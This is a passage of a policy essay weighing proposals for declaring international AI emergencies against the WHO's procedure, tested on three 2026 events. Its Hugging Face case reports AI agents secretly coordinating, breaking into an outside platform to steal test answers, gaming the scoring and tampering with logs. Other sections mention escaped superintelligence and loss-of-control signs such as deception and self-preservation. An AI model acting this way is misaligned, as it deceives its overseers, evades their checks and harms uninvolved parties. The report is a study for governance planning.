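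It is also unclear whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government did not publish evidence against it. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

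Anthropic also complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on such discoveries. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal would score a method of bypassing safeguards on four things: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale could help officials compare incidents, but it covers only safeguard bypasses, and the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to judge.

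### Emergency plans in China and Britain

China has gone further than most countries in making AI part of its ordinary emergency planning. Zhang and colleagues explain that its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

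1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Most of China's existing rules address harmful content and ordinary security failures, though officials have also begun to discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

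Zhang and colleagues want regulators to prepare for such catastrophes by requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what to do if they find them. For example, a company might commit to suspending access to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. This would settle some disagreements about how to respond before an emergency, but it would work best for dangers that tests can reveal and would be less useful for an unexpected failure involving several companies' systems.

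Chinese regulators have also acted without waiting for a catastrophe. When companies and local governments rapidly adopted the open-source AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data.

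The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed giving the British government new emergency powers. Such powers could be valuable, but a government can use them directly only against companies and equipment within its reach. For example, Britain could restrict an American company's model within Britain, while the United States could order the company to withdraw it everywhere.

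### Truby's plan for the United Nations

The proposal closest to the WHO's arrangement comes from a *TIME* essay by Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that AI has caused, whether through the way people built or used it or because it malfunctioned. The event must also threaten serious harm across borders and be too much for any one country to handle alone.

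The two requirements that follow the cause resemble those for a PHEIC. The last is stricter, because a PHEIC need only "potentially" require a coordinated response. Read literally, this last requirement might exclude an incident that the United States could handle alone but that overwhelmed a dozen poorer countries. A better test would be whether the event exceeds the capacity of the countries it affects.

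Truby would also include events in which AI is only a suspected cause, or one of several plausible causes. Investigators may take a long time to establish an AI system's role, or never establish it. The WHO had a similar problem with Zika, but Chan could declare an emergency before scientists had proved the cause, because a PHEIC can have any origin.

An AI body could not ignore the cause so easily, because if it did, it would be responsible for every serious power cut and cyberattack. Yet AI is now part of so much software that someone could suspect it in almost any large failure. Truby therefore asks governments to agree on criteria for a credible suspicion, but does not propose any.

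How strong the suspicion should be depends on what officials would do about it. The decision model used earlier for disease outbreaks can illustrate this, with its threshold of C/(C + H) now applying to the probability that AI is responsible. Suppose that either of two measures would avert 100 units of harm:

| Measure | Cost if the suspicion is false | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask companies to share their records | 1 | 1% |
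| Pause a widely used model | 30 | 23% |

At a probability of 10%, officials should ask for the records but leave the model running. A single threshold for "suspected" would therefore be too high for requesting records or too low for shutting down a model. An AI body could declare an emergency on a fairly weak suspicion if the declaration only started an exchange of information, but it should require much stronger evidence before asking anyone to switch off a system that hospitals or banks rely on.

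Under the rest of Truby's plan, governments would agree on triggers and a basic severity scale for deciding when to move from a routine incident to an international alert. They would name a global coordinator who could quickly bring together technical experts, police and disaster specialists. Countries and companies would connect their reporting systems to exchange essential information within minutes. Officials would also prepare authenticated messages to send by radio or other analogue means, in case people could no longer trust what they saw online.

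Finally, they would list measures to contain the damage, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Each country would name a 24-hour contact point, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and take part in joint exercises.

Truby wants the UN to oversee this because it includes countries outside the main alliances and could help those with little AI expertise. He does not want a new agency. He argues that existing law contains the necessary parts, including the IHR, the treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and the round-the-clock contact points that police use for cybercrime.

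This makes the plan cheaper, but leaves open Truby's central question of who decides that an incident has become an international emergency. He describes a coordinator who can convene people, but does not specify whether that coordinator could also declare an emergency or would have to wait for governments to agree. He also does not define the levels of his severity scale or list what should happen at each.

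In a second *TIME* essay, he considers an AI system far more intelligent than people that has escaped human control. The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his proposal for a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures. The framework would include a single authorised channel for communication and containment, because governments and companies might otherwise work against one another or negotiate separately with the system.

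RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also concentrates on failures of human control over autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its narrower focus allows more specific warning signs, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. But a definition limited to loss of control would exclude a criminal attack on a power grid that used a model that was still under human control. Truby's first definition would cover such an attack.

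### Chatham House's agreements prepared in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, starts from the view that governments will probably not agree on strong international rules until a crisis forces them to. It therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance, so that governments could adopt them quickly after a crisis. The treaties would be written in separate modules and include "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

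Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They conclude that reform after a crisis works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring systems already exist.

The history of the IHR only partly supports this. Governments rewrote the Regulations within two years of SARS, but after COVID-19 they took until 2024 to amend them and then missed their deadline for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. A draft prepared in advance would save time on wording, but governments might still disagree about who had to give something up.

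The other recommendations are for the crisis itself. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI safety institutes formal mandates and funding to respond to crises. Governments would also define in advance the conditions that trigger their own emergency powers, subject to democratic accountability. Technical staff would need tools to shut down models and distribute repairs, and diplomats would need private channels like the Cold War hotlines.

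This plan would let a country begin without waiting for a treaty, but countries might choose different triggers. If one government declared an emergency over a model and another saw only a software fault, the institutes might have the right tools but no common instruction to use them. The prepared treaties could reduce this problem, provided governments had also agreed on how to recognise a crisis that calls for them.

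### A proposal that cites the Emergency Committee

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its 2025 report on AI governance became more widely available online in November 2026. The lead authors are Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors include researchers from several countries and employees of Chinese technology companies.

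A World Internet Conference report proposes that countries be able to intervene together when they identify a potentially catastrophic or strategic risk. They might suspend dangerous research, stop the deployment of a model or freeze its funding. In an appendix, the report cites the IHR Emergency Committee as the relevant experience for this kind of rapid response.

The comparison works for speed, since an Emergency Committee can meet within days, but neither the committee nor the Director-General has the power to close a laboratory or freeze a bank account. Governments that wanted to intervene jointly would need much stronger legal powers than those in the IHR, or would have to agree to use their own laws at the same time.

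The report also does not specify who would decide on an intervention or how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify it. These omissions matter because a mistaken order could stop useful research or bankrupt a company. They would matter less if the system only gave advice, which governments could reject.

The World Internet Conference suggests a UN platform for AI with a mandate from the General Assembly and some power to oversee implementation. International conventions could gradually add binding duties for states. Experts would handle routine risks, and senior government leaders would join discussions of the most serious ones. The UN's scientific panel could help classify the risks. This arrangement would help bring a problem to leaders' attention, but they would still need a rule for what to do if they disagreed.

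### The proposals compared

The table compares these ideas with the WHO's procedure. Some would not create a formal declaration, so the second column also covers decisions to intervene.

| Arrangement | Who would decide | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO procedure | Director-General, normally after hearing experts | The three tests for a PHEIC | Non-binding recommendations |
| Truby's plan for AI emergencies | UN mechanism with a coordinator; final decision-maker not named | Extraordinary event risking severe cross-border harm beyond one country's capacity, with AI at least suspected | Coordinated response, possibly with limits on AI services |
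| Truby's plan for escaped superintelligence | UN-backed framework | Agreed warning signs and triggers | Shutdown measures and a single channel for communication |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | National governments, supported by safety institutes | Trigger conditions and red lines agreed in advance | Technical intervention and quick adoption of prepared treaties |
| World Internet Conference | Not named | Potentially catastrophic or strategic risk | Joint suspension of research, deployment or funding |
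| Zhang and colleagues | Developers, under rules set by Chinese regulators | Dangerous capabilities found in tests | Safety measures chosen in advance |

The proposals describe the response in more detail than the decision to start it. Truby gives the fullest definition of an emergency, and Wilkinson and colleagues explain most clearly what governments should prepare. If the two were combined, a UN coordinator could declare that an event met an agreed definition, and governments could then use their own powers or adopt a treaty they had already drafted.

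Combining them would also recreate a problem from 2009, when the WHO's move to phase 6 activated vaccine contracts. If a declaration automatically led to limits on a particular model, its developer and its competitors would have a strong reason to influence the experts. Governments could reduce that pressure by letting the declaration trigger only an exchange of information and an urgent meeting, with a separate decision on whether to restrict the model.

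## Three AI events of 2026 put to the WHO test

Applying the PHEIC definition to three AI events of 2026 can show which parts of it would work for AI incidents. This is only an exercise, because governments wrote the definition for threats to health. The adapted test keeps the three parts of Article 1 (an extraordinary event, a risk of international spread and a potential need for coordination) but replaces "spread of disease" with "spread of harm", which makes it less strict than Truby's definition. The exercise assumes that a committee like the WHO's, with the power only to advise, met while each event was unfolding.

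### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. It meant each agent to work alone, but many of them began to communicate with each other, and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote it.

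Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in a post with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that roughly 700 agents coordinated with one another.

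OpenAI was in the best position to know what the agents had done because it held their records, although Hugging Face could have noticed the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had broken in to steal the test solutions, according to The Decoder. The IHR allow a state three days to assess and report an outbreak. The investigators spent six days at the company and published their report on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period they examined.

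The break-in was clearly extraordinary, because hundreds of agents had worked together against a company that had nothing to do with the test. But The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described similar cases and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. If agents often escape their test environments to cheat, the next case may look ordinary, as mpox did in central Africa, even if it does as much damage.

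The test of international spread is harder to apply. Developers in many countries download files from Hugging Face, so if the agents had altered those files, they could have caused harm in all of those countries. A committee meeting on 13 July would not have known whether this had happened. A cautious member could have argued that Article 1 requires only a risk of spread. Another could have replied that the agents were trying to score well on a test, and that there was no evidence yet of harm in any other country.

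The case for international coordination was weak, since both companies could investigate their own systems and the US government could deal with OpenAI directly. The best argument for it was that developers in other countries might be running similar tests with the same weaknesses. That is a good reason to warn them but hardly one to declare a global emergency, so the committee should probably have advised against it.

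A WHO-style committee could still have given useful advice, mostly to companies. Hugging Face needed to check the files that other people download. Any company testing such agents needed to find out whether its own had been communicating, and to keep the agents' records where the agents could not change them. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs, which is also a reason for a committee to be careful with the evidence. METR asked AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The committee would have had to send this advice to governments and hope that they passed it on to the companies.

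A false alarm might have led companies to stop testing what their agents can do, which would have made it harder to find dangerous abilities before releasing a model. It might also have driven developers away from a safe platform. A late alarm would have made little difference to Hugging Face once the attack had ended, but it would have left other companies unaware of a problem they could have fixed.

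### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

The second case has no clear start date. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen an increase in attackers exploiting weaknesses.

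Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The increase had begun about two months before the forecast. This problem is familiar in public health, where an outbreak can grow for weeks before it appears in the statistics. The victim and any security firm it hires are usually the first to know about an attack, and neither can tell from one incident that attacks are rising everywhere.

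American officials were also describing events that had begun months earlier. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), dates the FBI's first alert to 13 November. That alert concerned an open-source tool that automates attacks, which people had been misusing since at least August. On 5 December the bureau widened the warning in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It reported campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October, including governments and police forces. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's required term for AI.)

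The attacks easily met the tests of international spread and coordination. Attackers in one country can target victims in many others, and the same open-source tool had reportedly been involved in a breach at the European Commission. National agencies would need to share what they knew about the attackers and their methods.

It is much less clear whether the attacks were extraordinary. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. By this account, the rise was like a bad influenza season, which may fill hospitals without involving a new virus. But on 1 December the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which suggests that it thought the technology itself had changed considerably.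 A count of incidents would have helped the committee decide, but the FBI did not publish one or name any victims.

The committee would also have had to decide which incidents to include. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that technology failures had disrupted Microsoft's services and several US agencies a few weeks earlier. Officials blamed most of these on technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. To respond in time, the committee would have had to act without proof in every case, while not exaggerating the danger by counting every outage as a possible AI attack.

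By 24 November there was a reasonable case for declaring an emergency, if members accepted that a sharp rise in ordinary attacks was extraordinary. They could have asked governments to count AI-assisted attacks using a common definition, as the Zika committee did for microcephaly. They could also have asked companies to look for people illegally reselling access to their models, a practice the NCSC had named as one reason the attacks were cheap. Their advice to everyone else would mostly have repeated the basic security advice that national agencies were already giving organisations.

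Asking a website to remove the attack tool would have achieved little by then. GitHub, a site for sharing software, had stopped hosting it on 8 October. According to ThreatRoundup, a search of data collected between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427 of the tool's control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it shows that a recommendation to withdraw software can do little once people have copies.

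A false alarm would have done little harm at first, because organisations benefit from fixing known weaknesses even if attacks are not increasing. The harm would have grown if the committee kept renewing the emergency every three months. Criminals are unlikely to stop using AI, so the emergency might have lasted as long as the one for polio. A late alarm would have left organisations exposed for several months, but perhaps few would have listened to an earlier one, since the NCSC's main complaint was that organisations had tolerated known weaknesses for far too long.

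### The cryptography warnings

Cryptography protects messages, bank logins and software updates with mathematical problems that are too hard for computers to solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems. Nobody has built one, but governments had already begun replacing the vulnerable methods with "post-quantum" ones. In late November and early December 2026 the public heard about two separate sets of AI discoveries, and many people confused the two.

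The first set concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic gave its results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, on 16 November and published them on 30 November. CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It explained that if one part of these systems were made larger, security against quantum attacks would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. But the standards keep that part at a fixed size and gain security in another way. The new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions.

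The mathematics was extraordinary, but it posed too little practical risk to justify a declaration. The cryptographers advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level that each use allowed. They also urged standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics. Their review is the closest counterpart to an Emergency Committee in the three events, because they were independent specialists who examined the evidence and published their reasons within two weeks. However, Anthropic chose when to consult them and which results to show them.

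The second set of discoveries was more worrying, and the public learned much less about it. According to a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, researchers at the two companies were testing unreleased models "in recent months" when they separately found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC heard about the weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels.

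The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA (the US agency that protects classified networks) and two other US cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement. They did not name the affected methods and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The two messages were probably meant for different people, since an intelligence service may go to great lengths to read a military network, while most of the public faces no comparable danger. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, instead took them as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government.

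Officials elsewhere broadly agreed about the danger but not about the timetable. The British prime minister's office accepted the American assessment (*Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, The News International, 2026). The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reported that the European Commission shared the concern and that German authorities might shorten their deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI aimed to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

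The undisclosed weaknesses probably met all three tests. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA is "quite rare". The same methods protect data in many countries, so an attack that worked in one would probably work in others. Coordination also matters, because two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same method.

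The main argument against a declaration is that harm seemed unlikely. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said the public "should not worry about their bank account security". But the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. If so, secrets that must stay safe for many years are at risk now, even if nobody can yet decrypt them. The committee could not have weighed these arguments properly without confidential details that the US government might have refused to share.

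A committee with access to those details could have helped most by clearing up the confusion. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) described how specialists were publishing different guesses about which methods were affected, while the US standards agency, NIST, named none. The committee could have told governments which systems to upgrade first and suggested a common timetable. It would have advised the public to install updates and otherwise do nothing. It could also have asked the two companies to show the results confidentially to outside cryptographers, as Anthropic had done with its lattice research.

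The companies opposed restrictions on their own cryptographic research, arguing that laboratories elsewhere could make the same discoveries. They had an interest in arguing this, but CIRG's cryptographers also welcomed such research as long as companies disclose the results responsibly. The committee would have had little reason to recommend stopping it.

Under the decision rule used for MERS and Zika, the harm from a false alarm here depends on how fast the committee asks people to switch. Planned upgrades are useful even if the alarm is false, because quantum computers also threaten the old methods. Soghoian warned that a rushed switch would cost far more and could take important systems offline. A late alarm would give adversaries more time to collect data that they may later be able to read.

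The December warnings also had a drawback that disease alerts seldom have. Officials frightened people without telling them what was wrong. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. A fuller announcement would have calmed some of these fears, but it might also have helped attackers, because naming a weak encryption method tells them where to look. The WHO doesn't have this problem with Ebola, since publishing what it knows doesn't make the virus more dangerous.

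### Results of the exercise

| Event | Extraordinary? | Risk through international spread? | Potentially requires coordination? | Who knew first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Unclear in July | Weak case | OpenAI or Hugging Face |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Victims and security firms |
| Lattice results | Yes, as mathematics | Too little practical risk | Yes, on standards | Anthropic |
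| Undisclosed weaknesses | Yes | Probably, though nothing "spreads" | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI |

"Extraordinary" is as vague for AI as it is for health. Officials could apply it more consistently if governments kept comparable counts of incidents. The word "event" fits AI surprisingly well, because the Regulations use it both for an outbreak of disease and for an occurrence that creates the potential for disease. By analogy, an AI event could be an attack or the discovery of a weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

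"Potentially require a coordinated international response" also applies to AI, but it would exclude even fewer events than it does in health, because companies offer software across borders from the start. Deleting "potentially" would make the test more useful. The break-in would then fail, based on what was known in July, while the cyberattacks and the undisclosed weaknesses would still pass.

"International spread" needs rewriting. A virus has to travel from one country to another, but a weakness in cryptography exists wherever people use the affected method. A better test would be a risk of serious harm in several states, whether the harm moves between them or arises in each one separately. The word "serious" would be necessary because "harm" alone could include a short interruption to a shopping website. The drafters would also have to decide whether stolen data or lost money is enough,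 or whether the harm must threaten people's safety or the services they rely on.

Even with better wording, members could disagree about how soon the harm must come. Article 1 does not require an immediate threat, so the undisclosed weaknesses can meet the definition even though officials on both sides of the Atlantic urged calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official quoted by Soghoian, called the issue a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Adding the word "imminent" would settle the disagreement in Joyce's favor, but it would also prevent early declarations about threats that take years to prepare for. Members would vote yes on the cryptography findings if they think a declaration should get governments to start a long job together, but no if they think it should tell people to drop other work.

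Members could also disagree about whether the cryptography findings were an AI emergency. AI agents carried out the break-in, and criminals used AI in the autumn attacks, but the weaknesses in cryptography had always existed and would be just as dangerous if a person had found them. One member might therefore leave them to the agencies that already oversee encryption. Another might reply that AI had changed how quickly such weaknesses are found, and that a company in another country might not report the next one to any government.

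## Whether an international AI body could hold the power to declare

Even if governments agreed on a definition of an AI emergency, they would still have to authorise someone to apply it. The WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency because the World Health Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out. No international organisation can make rules for AI in this way.

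### Where the authority could come from

International organisations have only the powers that states give them. Heath cites a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice told the WHO that such organisations, unlike states, have no "general competence". The Court had accepted in 1949 that an organisation may also have unwritten powers if they are essential to its duties. But it would be hard to argue that declaring AI emergencies is essential to the duties of any existing body, so governments would need to create the power, and they have four plausible ways to do so.

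| Legal basis | What it could provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A power to declare, with binding duties to report and explain | Slow, and binds only the states that join |
| UN General Assembly resolution | An office and a committee with a mandate to declare | Cannot oblige states or companies to share information |
| The Secretary-General's existing authority | A public warning, or a letter to the Security Council | No agreed criteria or procedure |
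| Agreement among AI safety institutes | A joint technical alert | Speaks only for its members, whose governments control them |

A treaty would be the strongest basis for the power to declare AI emergencies. It could copy the WHO's opt-out procedure, so that later amendments would not need a new round of ratification. But treaties take years, while AI changes monthly or even weekly, as the World Internet Conference points out. The literature review *International AI Institutions* gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states founded in 1957 but whose inspectors did not get their present powers until 1997. The review also notes that the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists international efforts on AI from the OECD's 2019 principles to a 2024 Council of Europe convention, and none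 of them created an office that can declare an emergency.

The UN General Assembly could create a body to declare AI emergencies by resolution, as it has already created a scientific panel on AI. The resolution could give the body a definition of an emergency, a committee and a mandate to announce when an event meets the definition. Such resolutions generally do not bind states, but they would be enough for this purpose because the declaration would not bind states either. The Assembly could not make a government or a company hand over evidence, so a treaty is needed mainly to create a duty to inform. Governments could negotiate the treaty while the body was already working.

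The Secretary-General could act soonest, since nobody can stop him from calling something an emergency. But without criteria or a committee, his declaration would have little more influence than his other warnings about AI. The safety institutes have more of the necessary expertise. Their group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Chesterman and Hall (2026) in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Chesterman and Hall want an international AI agency to give the network a permanent home, and argue that the agency "need not begin as a universal treaty body".

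The WHO's history offers some support for starting informally. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, before it had any formal power to declare an emergency, its staff publicly advised travellers to avoid places such as Toronto and Hong Kong. Heath writes that wide praise for this swift response made the 2005 Regulations easier to adopt. An informal AI alert that proved right might similarly persuade governments to grant a formal power to declare emergencies, but a mistaken alert could end the experiment.

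### Is a power to declare cheap to grant?

Formally, states would give up very little. The head of the new body could not shut down a model, fine a company or inspect a data centre, and a government that disagreed with a declaration could ignore it. Many governments ignored the WHO's advice in 2020 without penalty. The arrangement would especially benefit countries with no large AI companies, because they would hear about dangers they could not detect themselves.

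But a declaration can have consequences even if it compels nobody. The SARS warnings probably did serious economic harm to the places they named, because travellers could act on them without waiting for a government. Heath points out that advice can also change a state's legal position without binding it. Under the IHR, a government that follows the WHO's recommendations is legally safe, whereas one that goes further must justify doing so. A company that ignored a recommendation during an AI emergency might likewise find it harder to defend itself in court.

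Governments have been reluctant to grant such powers. In 2024 they declined to give the UN Secretary-General even standing authority to convene an emergency platform, though the platform would have had no power to compel anyone. The African Union did give Africa CDC the power to declare emergencies, but most of the union's members could expect to benefit from an earlier alarm.

Letting an international body declare AI emergencies would be a small concession for most countries, but potentially a large one for the few that host the leading AI companies. The concession grows with every consequence that governments attach to a declaration. If a declaration automatically restricted a model, the host country would be giving up control over part of its economy, and would bargain accordingly. The concession can stay small only while a declaration remains separate from any decision to restrict something.

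### Experts making a political decision

Heath argues that whether an emergency exists is ultimately a political question, because it depends on whether the circumstances justify extraordinary measures, and no list of criteria can settle that in advance. Choosing the advisers and the measures is also political. If an expert body makes these decisions, neither science nor a democratic mandate may fully justify them, and critics can attack the body on either ground.

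Officials may cite a formal rule to avoid stating their real reason for acting. In the early months of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the WHO left the response largely to its regional office and the affected governments. When an infected passenger flew from Liberia to Lagos on 20 July, the WHO treated the flight as turning a regional problem into an international one. Heath calls this justification "paper thin", since the virus had already reached three countries. In Heath's account, the WHO had no accepted way to declare that governments could not cope, so it relied on a legalistic trigger instead. An AI body could use a casualty count or a model's score on a dangerous-capability test in the same way.

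Heath argues that procedural rules can restrain emergency powers, because rules about who decides, whom they must consult and what they must publish can be precise even when nobody can foresee the emergency. Some lawyers overlook such rules, Heath says, when they conclude that law cannot restrain emergency powers at all because any standard broad enough to cover the next crisis is too vague to limit anyone. Heath's argument is a good one for AI, since a duty to publish reasons would still apply even though a list of dangerous capabilities could be out of date within a year.

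Heath proposes "managed decentralization" for the decision itself. National authorities and professional networks would lead the response by default. An expert committee would meet early, before anyone knew whether there was an emergency, to debate whether those authorities and networks were coping, and would advise a declaration only if they were overwhelmed. Early meetings would suit AI well, since a committee that met regularly could discuss a worrying incident without causing alarm by convening. Judging capacity would be more awkward, because few committees would want to accuse the US government of being unable to control an American company's model. They could more easily ask whether the countries at risk of harm were able to protect themselves.

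None of this lets the public remove a decision-maker who repeatedly makes bad decisions. Heath welcomes scrutiny by outside bodies, such as the Council of Europe's parliamentary inquiry into swine flu, but warns that they may not be motivated to intervene and that they have interests of their own. An AI body would need built-in ways to hold its decision-makers accountable, such as a director elected by member states and an independent review after every emergency.

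### The threshold and the number of levels

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible threshold on ten incidents. Its framework applies eight criteria in order. It first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. It then checks for three events that always warrant international action: AI assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), and loss of control by the developer. These events qualify without proof of harm, just as countries must report even a single case of smallpox under the IHR. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

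Under the framework, five of the ten incidents warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three were discarded. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India, in which AI's role was unconfirmed. A body that could act on credible suspicion, as Truby proposes, might at least have issued an alert.

Harm that builds up gradually was the hardest to classify. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Each image or conversation might fall below the threshold on its own, so the framework caught these cases only by grouping them. Even then, neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, which suggests the researchers' judgement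 mattered more than the flowchart implies.

Such problems also have no clear beginning or end. If their existence alone counted as an emergency, the emergency would be permanent, as the polio one nearly is. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. This test would be a good replacement for "extraordinary" in the WHO's definition. An event would qualify if it was new, or if an existing problem had become markedly worse. However, applying the test requires knowing what is normal, and most of the data belongs to the companies.

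Drafters could instead define an emergency by a numerical threshold. California's law on advanced AI models sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are clear, but officials would often have to wait until the harm had happened. Gomez and colleagues also note that a breach causing psychological harm to 10,000 people would not meet this threshold. A better arrangement would combine a broad definition with a short list of events, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, after which the committee must meet but need not advise a declaration.

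Two levels of declaration would be enough. The body would issue an alert to ask governments and companies to share information, and declare an emergency to bring governments together and issue recommendations. The director could issue alerts without the committee, leaving it only the harder question of whether to declare an emergency, so that a divided committee could not settle for an alert.

### Who advises, and what they publish

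Heath's principle of "epistemic openness" is that advisers' competence should match the consequences of their advice. An AI committee would therefore need more than machine-learning researchers. It might include people who run hospitals, banks and power grids, and specialists in security, law and public communication. Heath admits that too many perspectives can produce confusing advice, and that the group with the best access to technical knowledge may dominate anyway. On an AI committee, that group would probably be the people closest to AI companies.

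Conflicts of interest could bias members for or against declaring an emergency. In 2009 critics worried that drug companies would gain from an emergency declaration. In AI, the developer of a suspect model would lose from one and its competitors might gain, so employees of both would have a conflict. Banning everyone who had ever worked for an AI company would exclude too much of the field. It would be more practical to bar current employees, paid consultants and shareholders from membership but let them give evidence and leave before the discussion. The body could publish members' past ties and invite objections and comments on missing expertise.

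To make disagreement visible, Heath proposes that each member write a short statement before the meeting, giving a recommendation, the reasons for it and perhaps the evidence that would change their mind. In 2009 the WHO circulated Chan's draft statement during the meetings, so members knew her position while they were still debating. Advisers have since split over COVID-19 and mpox, so Heath's worry that they never disagree seems outdated, but written statements would still show what each member thought before hearing the others.

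Heath considers publishing these statements, but warns that making the whole discussion public might drive the real debate into private conversations. As with the WHO, publishing how members split and why, without naming them, would avoid most of this problem. But in a field this small, members who depend on a company for research funding or access to models might still soften their views.

### Acting first and stopping on time

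The WHO's head can declare an emergency before a committee meets, and the head of an AI body would need this power more often. Suppose, as in the calculation for Ebola, that a false alarm does 15 units of harm and that the committee would have prevented it. If waiting for the committee does 1 unit of harm when the threat is real, waiting is better when the chance of a false alarm exceeds 1/(1 + 15), or about 6%. If the event moves so fast that waiting does 10 units of harm, that threshold rises to 10/(10 + 15), or 40%.

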